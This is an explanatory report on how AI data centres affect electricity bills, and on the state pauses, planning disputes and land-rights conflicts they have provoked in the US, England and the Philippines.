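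### How a data centre changes other customers' bills

An electric utility has to pay for its power lines, substations and, in some states, power plants, however much electricity its customers use. It recovers these fixed costs through rates that a state commission approves. A large new customer brings in revenue but may also need new equipment. If the network already has spare capacity, the utility can spread the same costs over more sales and everyone's rate can fall. If the utility has to build a lot and spreads the cost across all its customers, rates rise.

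Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $900 million a year, sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), and charges all customers the same rate. A data centre then asks for about 230 MW, or 2 billion kWh a year if it runs constantly. The table shows the fixed-cost part of the bill for a household that uses 10,000 kWh a year.

| Situation | Fixed costs a year | Sales (kWh) | Cost per kWh | Household pays |
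|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $900 million | 10 billion | 9 cents | $900 |
| It needs little new equipment | $960 million | 12 billion | 8 cents | $800 |
| It needs a lot of new equipment | $1,200 million | 12 billion | 10 cents | $1,000 |
| The utility builds the equipment, but the data centre never opens | $1,200 million | 10 billion | 12 cents | $1,200 |

At the old rate of 9 cents, the data centre would pay $180 million a year. Other customers gain if serving it adds less than that to the utility's fixed costs, and lose if it adds more.

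Households fare worst when the utility builds for demand that never arrives. Developers make this more likely by requesting power for projects they may not complete. *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (Cobler, 2026) reports that forecasts implied Texas would have to more than quadruple its electricity production in six years or risk high prices and blackouts. The grid operator that produced them said they were wrong, because so many data centres had asked for connections prematurely.

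In regions with competitive electricity markets, a data centre can also raise the price of the power itself. The grid operator usually calls on the cheapest power plants first, then pays all of them the last plant's price. Suppose customers are using 10,000 MW and the last plant charges $40 per megawatt-hour. If a 230 MW data centre switches on and the operator has to add a plant that charges $50, the data centre pays $11,500 for an hour's power, but all the other customers together pay $100,000 more for theirs (10,000 × $10). This can happen even if the data centre has paid for every wire it needs. High prices encourage companies to build more power plants, but that takes years.

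### Which effect has been larger

The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, and in Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available in a future year. The price was about $29 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024, $270 for the next year and $329 for the year after. An auction in December 2025, for the year starting in June 2027, reached the price cap of about $333.

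PJM's independent market monitor calculated that the last three of these auctions would have cost about $23 billion less without data centres, a reduction of almost half. Part of that $23 billion was for data centres that utilities only expected, so households began paying for some data centres before they were built.

Evidence from earlier years is more favourable to the industry. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that average electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, generally fell in the states where electricity use had grown fastest between 2019 and 2024. This is consistent with utilities having spare capacity and spreading their costs over more sales. But the average covers all customers, and large users pay lower rates than households, so a new data centre can lower the average without reducing anybody's bill.

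In Virginia, JLARC found in 2024 that data centres were paying their full share of costs under existing rates. It still expected growing demand to add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household bill from the state's largest utility by 2040. Data centres seem to have helped hold rates down while utilities had spare capacity, and to have raised costs in the PJM region once demand began to exceed supply. The PJM figures can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in Texas, which has no capacity auction.

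Some state commissions have responded by setting separate rates for very large customers. Since July 2025, new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio have had to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they request, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests to the utility then fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW, which suggests many had been speculative. In November 2025, Virginia's commission approved similar terms for customers with demand of 25 MW or more. These rates protect households from paying for equipment that nobody uses, but they cannot stop a shortage of power from raising the market price.

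### Who can take part when a commission sets rates

A utility that wants to charge more files a rate case with its state commission. The commission's staff and other parties examine the utility's costs, submit evidence and question its witnesses. The commission then decides how much the utility may collect and how to divide that amount among households, small businesses and large industrial customers. That split largely determines whether households help pay for equipment that serves data centres.

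Members of the public can usually send comments, and many commissions hold hearings where customers can speak. A person or group that wants to become a party, with the right to see evidence and question witnesses, generally has to show that the outcome could affect them. Most states also have an office that represents households, such as Maine's Public Advocate or the Office of Public Utility Counsel in Texas. Cities and large companies often take part too. In 2025 Oncor, a Texas power-line company, asked to collect another $834 million a year, a 13 per cent increase. Cities and industrial customers were among the parties that reached a provisional settlement.

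A household that never uses AI counts the same in a rate case as one that uses it daily, because both pay the utility's rates. Virginia's test for zoning lawsuits excludes people whose loss is the same as everyone else's, but a small loss shared by a million customers is a central concern in a rate case. Paying those rates may give non-users who live far from a data centre their strongest formal claim.

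It is a claim about who pays, however, and the commission usually cannot decide whether a company builds on a particular site. Few households can afford a lawyer or an economist, so most depend on the public advocate. A utility may also negotiate a contract with one data centre outside a general rate case, as Tucson Electric Power did for Project Blue. A federal commission, rather than a state one, regulates wholesale markets such as PJM's, the source of much of the recent increase.

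Landowners have a different interest when a new power line would cross their property. Webb (2026), in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*, described a dispute over $33 billion of new lines in Texas that could serve data centres. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) reported that residents along the proposed routes, some of which run for hundreds of miles, complained that the approval process was too short for them to take part.

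### Maine's vetoed bill and New York's order

Maine's bill would have paused approvals for data centres of 20 MW or more until November 2027 while a state council studied their effects. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026. She accepted the case for a pause but objected that the bill had no exemption for a data centre planned at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, which she said had strong local support. A statewide pause protects towns that do not want a data centre, but it also stops towns that do. Maine still has no statewide pause, although some towns have voted on their own.

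New York's legislature passed a bill for a one-year moratorium in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted by executive order instead, Hughes (2026) reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. The order of 14 July applies to new data centres of 50 MW or more. King (2026) reported in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* that it pauses state environmental permits for a year while officials write rules to protect the environment and ratepayers. It was the first statewide pause in the country, according to Reisman (2026) in *Hochul to approve nation’s first state-level data center pause*.

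Hochul said that progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill", and also mentioned water and noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Business groups warned that the pause could harm the state (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). The pause halts $10 billion of development, according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026), though a one-year pause may delay some of those projects rather than end them.

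The order is due to last until July 2027. It delays new demand on the grid, but pausing environmental permits does not change how utilities divide their costs among customers. Its lasting effect on bills will depend on the rules the state adopts before the pause ends.

### Texas: an audit before connection

Texas is the second-largest American market for data centres, after Virginia. In August 2026 it had 335 in operation and at least 248 planned, according to *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026). The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, had received requests for more than 474,000 MW, over five times its record peak demand. About 90 per cent of the new requests were for data centres.

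A Texas law from June 2025 already requires sites of 75 MW or more to disclose information and, in some circumstances, accept limits on their power use, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. In June 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the state's Public Utility Commission to make data centres pay for any new power lines they need, and to ensure that connecting them lowers household rates. The second demand is much harder to meet, because a data centre that pays all its own costs may leave household rates unchanged and can still raise the market price of electricity.

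On 3 August Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit every data centre seeking a connection before any more could go ahead. Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) gave the stability of the grid as a reason. Abbott also complained that some data centres had failed to comply with a state survey of their water and power use. Developers had to provide information on five subjects:

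- tax breaks and other public money
- electricity use and any power plants of their own
- water use and cooling
- measures to protect neighbours from noise, light and traffic
- ownership

The audit covered fewer projects than the announcement suggested. ERCOT applied it to 250 to 300 projects, mostly data centres, in the first group it was studying. Their power requests total about 200,000 MW, The Gilmer Mirror reported. The group consists of sites of 75 MW or more, and ERCOT also planned to question sites between 25 and 75 MW, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). The order does not affect data centres already operating, the law firm Linklaters notes. Sites that generate all their own power and need no grid connection also fell outside the audit.

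ERCOT had already planned to check these projects, and in August it still aimed to finish the wider study by April 2027. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that advises the industry, concluded that the directive was "not a moratorium on data center development". At least 43 companies publicly supported Abbott's approach. Established developers may have expected to pass the audit and welcomed a check that would remove speculative rivals from the queue.

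The questions about neighbours may have little effect. State regulators told a legislative committee on 19 August that they had no explicit authority over effects on communities and would rely on developers' voluntary statements, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). They can ask how loud a data centre will be, but it is unclear whether they can refuse to connect it because of the noise.

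On 21 September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) called this the latest of several escalating steps before the November election. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reported that two watchdog groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, had found 35 permitting actions by the state's environmental regulator in the weeks that followed. The regulator had sped up an application or assigned engineers to it in 14 cases, approved stormwater coverage for 11 projects, certified emissions estimates for seven and issued public notices for three.

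Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause applied to approving permits, not processing them, and that the regulator had approved none. This is a fair answer for most of the 35 actions but is hard to reconcile with the stormwater approvals. The regulator said it was checking which applications the order covered and had paused those.

Abbott lost the election. By 17 November the regulator had resumed reviewing data centre permits (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). ERCOT had aimed to report on its audit by 10 December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*), but it finished earlier, and the permit reviews resumed after that (Focal News, 2026, *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause*). Focal News also reported that the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium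 after she takes office in January.

| | Maine | New York | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Bill, vetoed in April 2026 | Governor's order, 14 July 2026 | Governor's directive, 3 August 2026, extended on 21 September |
| Size of site | 20 MW or more | 50 MW or more | 75 MW or more, with questions for sites of 25 to 75 MW |
| What it pauses | Would have paused approvals until November 2027 | State environmental permits, for one year | Grid connections until the audit ends, and environmental permits until mid-November |
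| Position in early December 2026 | No statewide pause | Due to last until July 2027 | Audit reported complete; permit reviews resumed |

Rules that protect ratepayers can leave people near the site worse off. An analysis published in July by the American College of Environmental Lawyers argued that stricter rules for large grid customers were pushing Texas developers to build their own power plants. Nearly half the gas-plant capacity proposed in the state would supply data centres directly. When a data centre generates its own power, households in other counties are less likely to pay for new lines, but its neighbours may have to live with turbines like those in Southaven. The data centre also stops contributing to the grid's fixed costs, so other customers lose that possible benefit.

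### Federal bills and pre-emption

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt construction of new AI data centres until the country has national safeguards on AI. The bill aims to do much more than the state pauses, because the safeguards would cover AI itself, including its effects on jobs, as well as electricity bills and the environment. It has not become law.

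Other federal proposals focus on ratepayers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed making large data centres use power sources separate from the grid. That would protect households from many of the costs, but it could lead to more power plants beside data centres. Modern Action's *Texas data-center permitting raises air-pollution oversight questions* lists five related bills in Congress and describes a House bill, the Protecting Families from AI Data Center Energy Costs Act, as the most active. None of these proposals has become law either. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies signed a voluntary White House pledge to pay for the power and grid equipment their data centres need.

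Some governments have done the opposite by using pre-emption, where a higher government passes a law that takes a decision away from a lower one. West Virginia's 2025 law on state-certified data centres overrides local zoning, noise and lighting rules. As passed, it gave the host county only 30 per cent of the property tax from these data centres. A county can therefore lose control over a data centre as well as most of the tax revenue that might have made it worth hosting.

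Texas counties have no general power to zone land, so many rural residents have no rezoning vote to contest. Some Texas municipalities have adopted moratoriums and faced lawsuits, according to GovTech. Abbott's directive used the state's power over the grid to pause projects that a county would have had little authority to refuse.

President Donald Trump has tried to speed up construction without taking over local zoning. In July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to issue their own permits for data centres faster and to make federal land available. A second order, in December 2025, called for a national law that would override many state rules on AI but not those on data centre infrastructure, apart from general reforms to permitting. Neither order allows a developer to build on private land after a county has refused to rezone it.

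## A national government overrules a local refusal: Iver, England

In July 2025 the British government approved a 90 MW data centre that the local council had refused. The site is a former landfill at Iver, a village in Buckinghamshire just west of London. Two national campaign groups challenged the approval in court, and in January 2026 the government's lawyers admitted a "serious logical error" in the decision and accepted that the court should cancel the permission. The developer later agreed to make its environmental promises binding, so the project may still go ahead.

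### How a minister can take over a planning decision

In England a developer normally applies to the local council for planning permission, and can appeal to the national government if the council refuses. A planning inspector usually decides the appeal, but the Secretary of State, the minister in charge of housing and planning, can "recover" it, which means the minister decides after the inspector holds an inquiry and makes a recommendation. This power is less sweeping than West Virginia's pre-emption law, because the council can still refuse and the minister has to give reasons for overruling it.

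The minister can also "call in" an application before the council has decided it. At Iver the government recovered an appeal, although campaigners and some news reports say it called in the application.

Under section 35 of the Planning Act 2008, the minister can also direct that a nationally significant project go through the system for major infrastructure, where the council can comment but a minister decides. The government issued such directions for a data centre campus in Kent in July 2026, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Data Centre Campus, New Barn Road, Dartford* (2026), and for another in Norfolk on 4 December, according to its *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026).

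### The green belt and critical national infrastructure

The green belt is land around some English towns and cities that planning policy keeps mostly open, mainly to stop them spreading and merging. The land doesn't have to be beautiful, and the Iver site is an old landfill next to the M25, the motorway around London. A developer proposing an "inappropriate" building on green belt land has to show "very special circumstances", meaning benefits that clearly outweigh the harm.

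In September 2024 the government named data centres critical national infrastructure, a category that also includes energy and water systems. The main purpose was to protect them from cyberattacks and power cuts. The new status showed councils and inspectors how important ministers considered the industry, but it did not give any data centre planning permission or change the green belt test.

In December 2024 the government revised its national planning framework, telling councils to provide for data centres and introducing the "grey belt", which is green belt land that does little to stop sprawl, keep towns apart or protect historic towns. A building there is not "inappropriate" if it fills an unmet need, is in a sustainable location and does not fundamentally undermine the rest of the area's green belt.

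On 6 December 2024, just before the new framework came out, ministers approved a 65,000-square-metre data centre on the Court Lane industrial estate, also in Iver. Buckinghamshire Council had refused that one too, according to the BBC's *Rejected data centre gets approval after appeal*. The data centre on the former landfill was the third large green belt data centre that ministers approved on appeal, according to FTB Chambers' *Third Green Belt Hyperscale Data Centre Approved by Secretary of State* (2025).

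### Two applications for the same landfill

The developers, Greystoke Land and Altrad UK, first proposed three buildings with a total of 163,000 square metres of floor space and 147 MW of capacity. The council refused because it considered them inappropriate in the green belt, the Maidenhead Advertiser (2025) reported. In October 2023 a minister in the previous, Conservative government sided with the council and dismissed the developers' appeal. According to the law firm CMS, the need for more data centres did not amount to very special circumstances, though CMS thought a wider search for other sites might have changed the result.

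In March 2024 the developers applied again, for two buildings with less than half the floor space. The council refused in June, citing the location and the environmental impact, according to Jones Day's *Data centres one of the winners as the English planning system adapts* (2025). The government took over the decision on the appeal in October, and an inspector held a public inquiry in December. The new planning framework came out on the second day of the inquiry.

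The inspector recommended approval but did not think the site was grey belt, because it helped to stop London's sprawl. Matthew Pennycook, the housing and planning minister, decided the case on behalf of the Secretary of State, Angela Rayner. He classed the site as grey belt because he thought nearby houses, an electricity substation, the River Colne and the M25 would contain the development. National policy gives substantial weight to the harm that inappropriate development does to the green belt. Pennycook found that the project also met the other conditions, so it was not inappropriate development, and he gave no weight to the harm to the site's openness, which he agreed was moderate.

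The table shows the weights in the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's decision letter, *Appeal made by Greystoke Land and Altrad UK Limited* (2025).

| Consideration | For or against | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent jobs, on site and elsewhere | For | Substantial |
| Need for data centres | For | Significant |
| Lack of other sites | For | Significant |
| Investment | For | Significant |
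| Education and job outreach | For | Moderate |
| Measures to limit climate change | For | Moderate |
| Gains for wildlife | For | Moderate |
| Temporary jobs | For | Limited |
| Landscape and views | Against | Significant |
| Openness of the green belt | Against | None |

The need was for more capacity in the Slough Availability Zone, a cluster of data centres west of London that are close enough together to back each other up. The letter estimated that the zone would need another 2,486 MW between 2024 and 2029, of which Iver would supply about 3.6 per cent. The council accepted the need but disagreed about how much weight it deserved.

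Climate change appears in the table only as a point in the project's favour, because of its solar panels, heat pumps and high environmental rating. A 90 MW load running all year uses about 790 million kilowatt-hours, but the government did not count this against the project in its letter. One condition required at least 10 per cent of the site's "regulated" energy to come from local, renewable or low-carbon sources. In British building rules, regulated energy normally means heating, lighting and ventilation, so the condition probably did not cover the servers.

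### The legal challenge and the government's concession

Opponents had six weeks to challenge the decision in the High Court. In August 2025, Foxglove, which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, and Global Action Plan, an environmental charity, brought a case. They argued that the government had ignored the data centre's demand for electricity and water and had not properly considered its effect on the climate, according to *Legal challenge launched over government approval of Buckinghamshire hyperscale data centre* (2025), a statement by their lawyers, Leigh Day.

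Their strongest point concerned the environmental impact assessment (EIA). Before approving certain kinds of large project, English authorities must decide whether the project is likely to have significant environmental effects, a step called "screening". If it is, the developer must publish a full assessment, the public can comment on it, and the authority must take it into account.

At Iver, the Planning Inspectorate, the agency that employs the inspectors, had decided that an environmental impact assessment (EIA) was unnecessary. It judged the environmental harm to be small partly because of measures the developer had described, such as joining the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, an industry pledge that covers low-carbon power. But the government's planning permission did not require the developer to carry out all of these measures.

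The government first argued that it could make the measures binding later, when the developer submitted its detailed designs. It abandoned this defence after a Supreme Court judgment in another planning case, *CG Fry*, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Government concedes judicial review over “serious logical error” in data centre approval*. On 19 January 2026 government lawyers wrote that the permission should be quashed (cancelled).

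The challengers' lawyers had argued that the government assessed electricity for the site's office functions but not the "much larger amounts" needed to run and cool the computers, according to ARY News' *UK court gives go-ahead to challenge to large data centre*. The government's concession was narrow, and it did not accept that it had to assess the climate emissions from running the computers. A court ruling on that question could have affected almost every large data centre in England.

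Greystoke continued to defend the permission, but on 22 January the High Court allowed the case to proceed on all grounds, according to Leigh Day's *Government admits to “serious error” as permission granted for legal case* (2026). In *Government concedes Buckinghamshire data centre judicial review*, the law firm Gowling WLG expected the court to quash the permission and the government to then refuse the project because it had no environmental impact assessment.

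In April, however, Greystoke accepted that a contract with the council would have to make its environmental measures binding. Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026) called this a precedent. The agreement may influence other developers, but it does not bind later courts as a judgment would. According to Global Action Plan's *Landmark data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections* (2026), people in Iver still faced having the data centre imposed on them. Neither group said whether the court had quashed the 2025 permission. In early December 2026 it was still unclear whether that permission stood or a minister would have to decide again.

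### Whether the national interest should prevail

The argument for letting ministers overrule councils is that a data centre's benefits spread across the country while many of its harms fall on one place. Suppose a project brings benefits worth £100 million, of which the host area receives £2 million, and causes £10 million of harm, all of it local. The host area loses £8 million, so its council has good reason to refuse, although the country would gain £90 million. If every council reasons this way, the country builds too few data centres. Ministers answer to voters across the country, so they can count the whole benefit.

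English councils may have less reason than American counties to accept a data centre. The councils keep only part of the business property tax they collect, whereas data centres supply up to 31 per cent of local revenue in parts of Virginia.

But English councils don't always refuse data centres. Hertsmere, north of London, approved one on green belt land, and the developer agreed to pay £2 million towards local buses, Jones Day reported. In October 2026 Buckinghamshire Council, which had refused both Iver projects, approved an Amazon data centre with 27 backup generators near the M25 despite fears about air quality. *Amazon gets green light to build huge tech hub near M25* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon will pay £600,000 to offset the pollution. These approvals might mean that councils can weigh the national interest for themselves. The councils may instead have expected to lose an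 appeal, in which case the minister's power influences decisions even when nobody uses it.

The campaign groups reply that many of the harms are national too. A data centre's emissions affect the whole country's climate targets, and its electricity comes from a shared grid. A minister who overrules a council because of national benefits should therefore assess the national harms as carefully, and at Iver the government did not. Foxglove and Global Action Plan want every data centre to have a full environmental impact assessment, and want developers to show that their projects will not increase Britain's total emissions or make local water shortages worse. They also want the government to assess the combined effect of all planned sites. Foxglove says that building every large data centre in the planning system would double the country's electricity use. That figure is best read as an upper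 limit, since developers often propose projects they never build.

In August 2026 the government said there should be no "blank cheque for Big Tech" and that developers must plan to use clean power. Rosa Curling, Foxglove's co-executive director, replied that there was still no sign of the promised National Policy Statement on data centres (Hegarty, 2026, *Foxglove comment on UK Green Party's call to "put the brakes"*). The statement would set the policy for projects that ministers decide under the Planning Act. Without it, ministers have to judge the national interest site by site.

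Better environmental assessment would not settle the dispute for Iver's residents. An environmental impact assessment (EIA) makes the government consider a project's effects but does not oblige it to refuse permission, so a minister could assess the effects properly and still approve the same building. Ministers had approved two large data centres in Iver in about seven months when Leigh Tugwood of the Iver Heath Residents' Association complained that "there's nothing in it for us". Even if the national interest justifies leaving a place like Iver worse off, that does not explain why its residents should go uncompensated.

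### Who could object at each stage

| Stage | Who could take part | What they could argue | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Anyone could send comments | Any planning reason, such as traffic, views or pollution | Buckinghamshire Council |
| Appeal | Only the developers could start it; the council defended its refusal, and others could write in or ask to speak at the inquiry | Any planning reason | The minister, after the inspector's report |
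| High Court | People or groups the court accepted as having a real interest in the decision | Only that the decision was unlawful | A judge |

It did not matter at any of these stages whether an objector used AI. The system does favour developers, because they can appeal against a refusal but neighbours cannot appeal against an approval. If the council had approved the data centre, opponents could only have gone to court, where a judge would not have considered whether the landfill was a good place for it.

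Foxglove and Global Action Plan did not have to own or occupy property near the site. Virginia's test for zoning cases would have required that, but English courts are usually more generous to established campaign groups in environmental cases. Virginia's rule also requires a distinctive harm. Under a rule like that, it would be difficult for anyone to sue over climate change, because it does not harm anyone in Iver more than it harms people elsewhere.

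National groups can also pay for lawyers that a village might struggle to afford, but they may not want the same result as the neighbours. The April agreement dealt with the source of the data centre's power but did not change the location of its buildings. Both Global Action Plan and the Iver Heath residents have since called for a moratorium.

Foxglove is now preparing a similar case against a local approval. On 27 October 2026 Central Bedfordshire Council gave permission for two data centre buildings at Houghton Regis, which Amazon is expected to occupy, without requiring an EIA. The council says its decision was appropriate (Business Quarter, *Data centre planning faces emissions challenge*, 2026). The previous month, the government took over the final decision on a £9.5 billion data centre at Stewartby from the same council (Hutchinson, *Fears for local wildlife as £9.5bn Stewartby data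 centre bypasses local council*, 2026).

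## Data centres planned for foreign companies: New Clark City in the Philippines and Cerrillos in Chile

Residents in the Philippines and Chile have opposed large technology sites that were planned for foreign companies and would serve many people in other countries. A US-backed industrial hub at New Clark City, north of Manila, could displace Indigenous Aeta people, who may have a legal right to refuse it. In Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Google planned to cool a data centre with groundwater until an environmental court ordered officials to reassess the effect on the aquifer.

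### The hub at New Clark City

The Philippine hub would cover about 1,620 hectares (4,000 acres), slightly more than Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. The site is in the town of Capas, in Tarlac province, on land once part of a US military base. A state agency, the Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), owns the land and is overseeing the project.

The hub would be the first built under Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. Le (2026), in *Trump's Philippines Visit Sparks Protests Over US-led Pax Silica Project*, reports that the coalition excludes China and that the Philippines joined on 16 April 2026. Inquirer's *US, PH eye Luzon 'economic security zone'* (2026) reported that the State Department said the site would "secure inputs vital to American and global supply chains".

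It is unclear how much of the hub would be data centres. In June the BCDA said the hub would focus on AI computing, data centres and semiconductor supply chains, according to Bulatlat's *Independence Day marked by protest vs. US-backed AI hub* (2026). In August the agency's president, Joshua Bingcang, called this a misconception and said the site was for factories. He said a hyperscale developer had studied the area for two months but chose Malaysia because the Philippines lacked the electricity (Amor, *Pax Silica Tarlac site not for data centers, but manufacturing hubs*, 2026). In late November, The Filipino Post's *Manila's High-Tech Plans Spark Land Rights Battle* (2026) still listed data centres among the businesses the hub was expected to attract.

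Even with factories, the site would use a lot of power and water. The BCDA expects the finished hub to need up to 3,000 MW of electricity and 65 to 90 million litres of water a day. The higher water figure is about 27,000 acre-feet a year, or 14 times what Tucson expected Project Blue to use, including its second site. Bingcang told Le that the hub would treat and recycle surplus water from rivers. The agency has awarded a contract for 500 MW of solar power, which in full sun would meet a sixth of the maximum demand. It has also discussed a gas plant.

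### What the government expects to gain

The Philippine government estimates that the hub could attract up to $70 billion of investment and create up to 200,000 jobs, in a country with more than three million unemployed people. Other official projections, reported by the Inquirer, are lower, at $40 billion to $70 billion and more than 130,000 jobs. The larger jobs figure is believable only if the hub is mostly factories, because JLARC found that a typical Virginia data centre has 50 workers, and at that rate 200,000 jobs would require 4,000 data centres.

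Semiconductors are the country's largest export, but Bingcang says its companies mostly do the less valuable work. The government hopes the hub will bring in more advanced manufacturing. Finance Secretary Frederick Go said in a statement published by the BCDA that the country would no longer be "supporting global industries from the margins". The ambition is reasonable, since the country already assembles, tests and packages chips and has large nickel reserves.

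The government has also kept some control over the site. It refused a US request to put the land under American law and give US personnel diplomatic immunity, according to ManilaShaker's *New Clark City Set for 1,618-Hectare AI Industrial Development*. Foreign investors can lease the land but not buy it. But the BCDA will charge no rent for the first two years, and it had not set the rent for later years when it announced the project.

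The forecasts are also early. Bingcang told a Senate hearing on 14 August that private investors would pay for construction, but those investors had not yet submitted a development plan, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Pax Silica plans still unclear as BCDA admits lack of local consultation* (2026). About 30 companies had expressed interest by November, and the BCDA had signed confidentiality agreements with potential investors.

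IBON Foundation, a Philippine research group, doubts that the investment would build Filipino-owned industry, according to Davao Today's *Pax Silica may bring billions, but not Filipino industries, IBON says*. In *Pax Silica and the Cost of "Progress"* (2026), a critical policy brief, CEC Philippines expects foreign companies and well-connected local businesses to capture much of the value.

### The protests and the offers for land

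Hundreds of activists protested in Manila on 12 June, Philippine Independence Day, and police stopped them from marching to the US Embassy. Alab Ayroso of Agham, a group of activist scientists, told Bulatlat that the hub would use Filipinos as cheap labour "for products we will not use". This is similar to the complaint about data centres from people who do not use AI, although Ayroso was talking about a whole country. Ayroso's claim is only partly true, since Filipinos use phones and online services that depend on the same chips.

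On 15 July, BCDA employees visited Mandor Matias, an Aeta farmer who grows rice and vegetables with his relatives on about three hectares. They offered 30 pesos ($0.47) per square metre for the land, about $14,100 in total, and asked him to sign a paper. They did not tell him why they wanted the land, according to *Will the new FPIC guidelines fast-track the Pax Silica hub* (Eco, 2026). Matias refused because he thought signing would mean accepting the payment. At that price, all 1,620 hectares would cost about $7.6 million, or about 0.01 per cent of the $70 billion investment the government hopes for.

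Eight days later Bingcang said the project would not displace any farmers or Indigenous people (Mitra, 2026, *BCDA assures no farmers will be displaced by Pax Silica Project*). That is hard to reconcile with what the agency was telling residents. In July the BCDA warned them in a letter that the project "could affect your occupied lands" (Times of Suriname, *Philippine tribe in limbo over US-led tech hub*). Petronila Capiz-Muñoz, an Aeta chieftain, said employees had told her community to leave by December and move about 16 kilometres away. The agency refused a freedom of information request for maps of the site's boundaries.

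Aeta leaders and farmers called for the project's cancellation in August. A petition against it had passed 526,000 signatures, according to GMA News' *Fearing for ancestral land, Aetas from Capas urge Pax Silica cancellation*. People could sign online, so the total reflects support for the campaign in general, not just opposition in Capas. Later that month, campaigners and Aeta members formed a national network (Magbanua, 2026, *Groups, Aeta community launch anti-Pax Silica network*). Thousands joined protests in November before President Trump's visit to Manila.

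In October researchers from Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, visited the area and interviewed 11 residents. They found that about 200 Aeta people in 40 homes might have to move. By then officials had identified a relocation site three kilometres away, but residents said moving there would cut them off from the streams they use for drinking and farming. Human Rights Watch expects the hub to displace hundreds of people in total, including farmers (*Philippines*, 2026).

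### Free, prior and informed consent in Philippine law

Most residents in earlier cases could object to a project but not refuse it. The Philippines' Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act of 1997 gives Indigenous communities a stronger right by requiring companies and government agencies to get their free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) for projects in their ancestral domain, the territory they have held since time immemorial. Consent must be free of pressure, come before the project starts, and follow a full explanation in a language the community understands. Reyes (2021), in *Free, Prior, and Informed Consent (FPIC)*, argues that the right to FPIC cannot be separated from a people's ownership of the land and the customary law that governs it.

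The National Commission on Indigenous Peoples (NCIP), a government body, runs the process. Under its 2012 guidelines, the main steps are:

1. An applicant seeks a permit, licence or lease. The government cannot grant it until the commission issues one of two certificates, according to Chambers' *Mining 2025*, a legal guide.
2. Commission staff visit the site to find out whether the project overlaps with or affects an ancestral domain. If it does neither, the commission issues a certificate of non-overlap, and the applicant needs no consent.
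3. If the project does affect an ancestral domain, the community holds assemblies to learn about it.
4. The community decides as a group. The NCIP guidelines say it should do this through its own "socio-political structures and practices", so a ballot is not required.
5. If the community agrees, it negotiates a memorandum with the applicant, covering its share of the benefits and what happens if something goes wrong.
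6. The commission's chairperson signs the second certificate, a certification precondition, which confirms that the community has consented.

If the community refuses, the commission cannot properly issue the second certificate. The Act protects ancestral domains even if a community has no formal title, but a community without one may have to prove the land is its own before anyone asks for its consent.

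### The revised consent rules

On 1 May 2026, two weeks after the Philippines joined Pax Silica, the commission announced that it had approved new guidelines. The table compares the two versions, as described by Human Rights Watch (2026).

| | 2012 guidelines | 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Time to hold an assembly | No strict deadline | 10 days after notification for large projects, 4 for small ones |
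| Time to reach a consensus | Up to two months | 30 days for large projects, 7 for small ones |
| Site visit before a certificate of non-overlap | Required | Not always required |
| Evidence for that certificate | The site is clearly outside any ancestral domain and the project will not affect one | Documents showing property rights older than the 1997 Act may be enough |

Deadlines give investors more certainty, and without them a community could also wait for years. But 30 days is very little time to understand a project this size, find independent advice and reach a consensus by the community's own customs. Raymond Marvic Baguilat, who heads a programme on Indigenous law at the University of the Philippines, questions whether a people has self-determination if the government sets the timetable.

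The change to the certificate of non-overlap may matter more, because a certificate can remove the need for consent altogether. LRC-KsK, a Philippine legal advocacy group, calls the certificate a loophole because a company could obtain one with property documents and start work before the community had established that the land was its ancestral domain. The new rules also remove some of the ways communities can dispute a certificate.

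The new ground could particularly help the BCDA. The agency says a 1992 law designated the New Clark City site for industrial development, five years before the Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act, so it could argue that its rights over the land came first. In August the commission still had to consult Congress before it could publish and enforce the new guidelines, according to Human Rights Watch.

### Whether anyone has asked for the Aeta's consent

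There is no report that the commission has carried out the consent process for the hub. The BCDA says the site is public land outside any recognised ancestral domain, and Bingcang told the Senate that the Aeta there have no title to it. The Aeta say their families have lived, farmed and buried their dead on the land for generations. Capiz-Muñoz's community has been seeking a title since at least 1994, and one elder told reporters that the community had documents from the Spanish colonial period.

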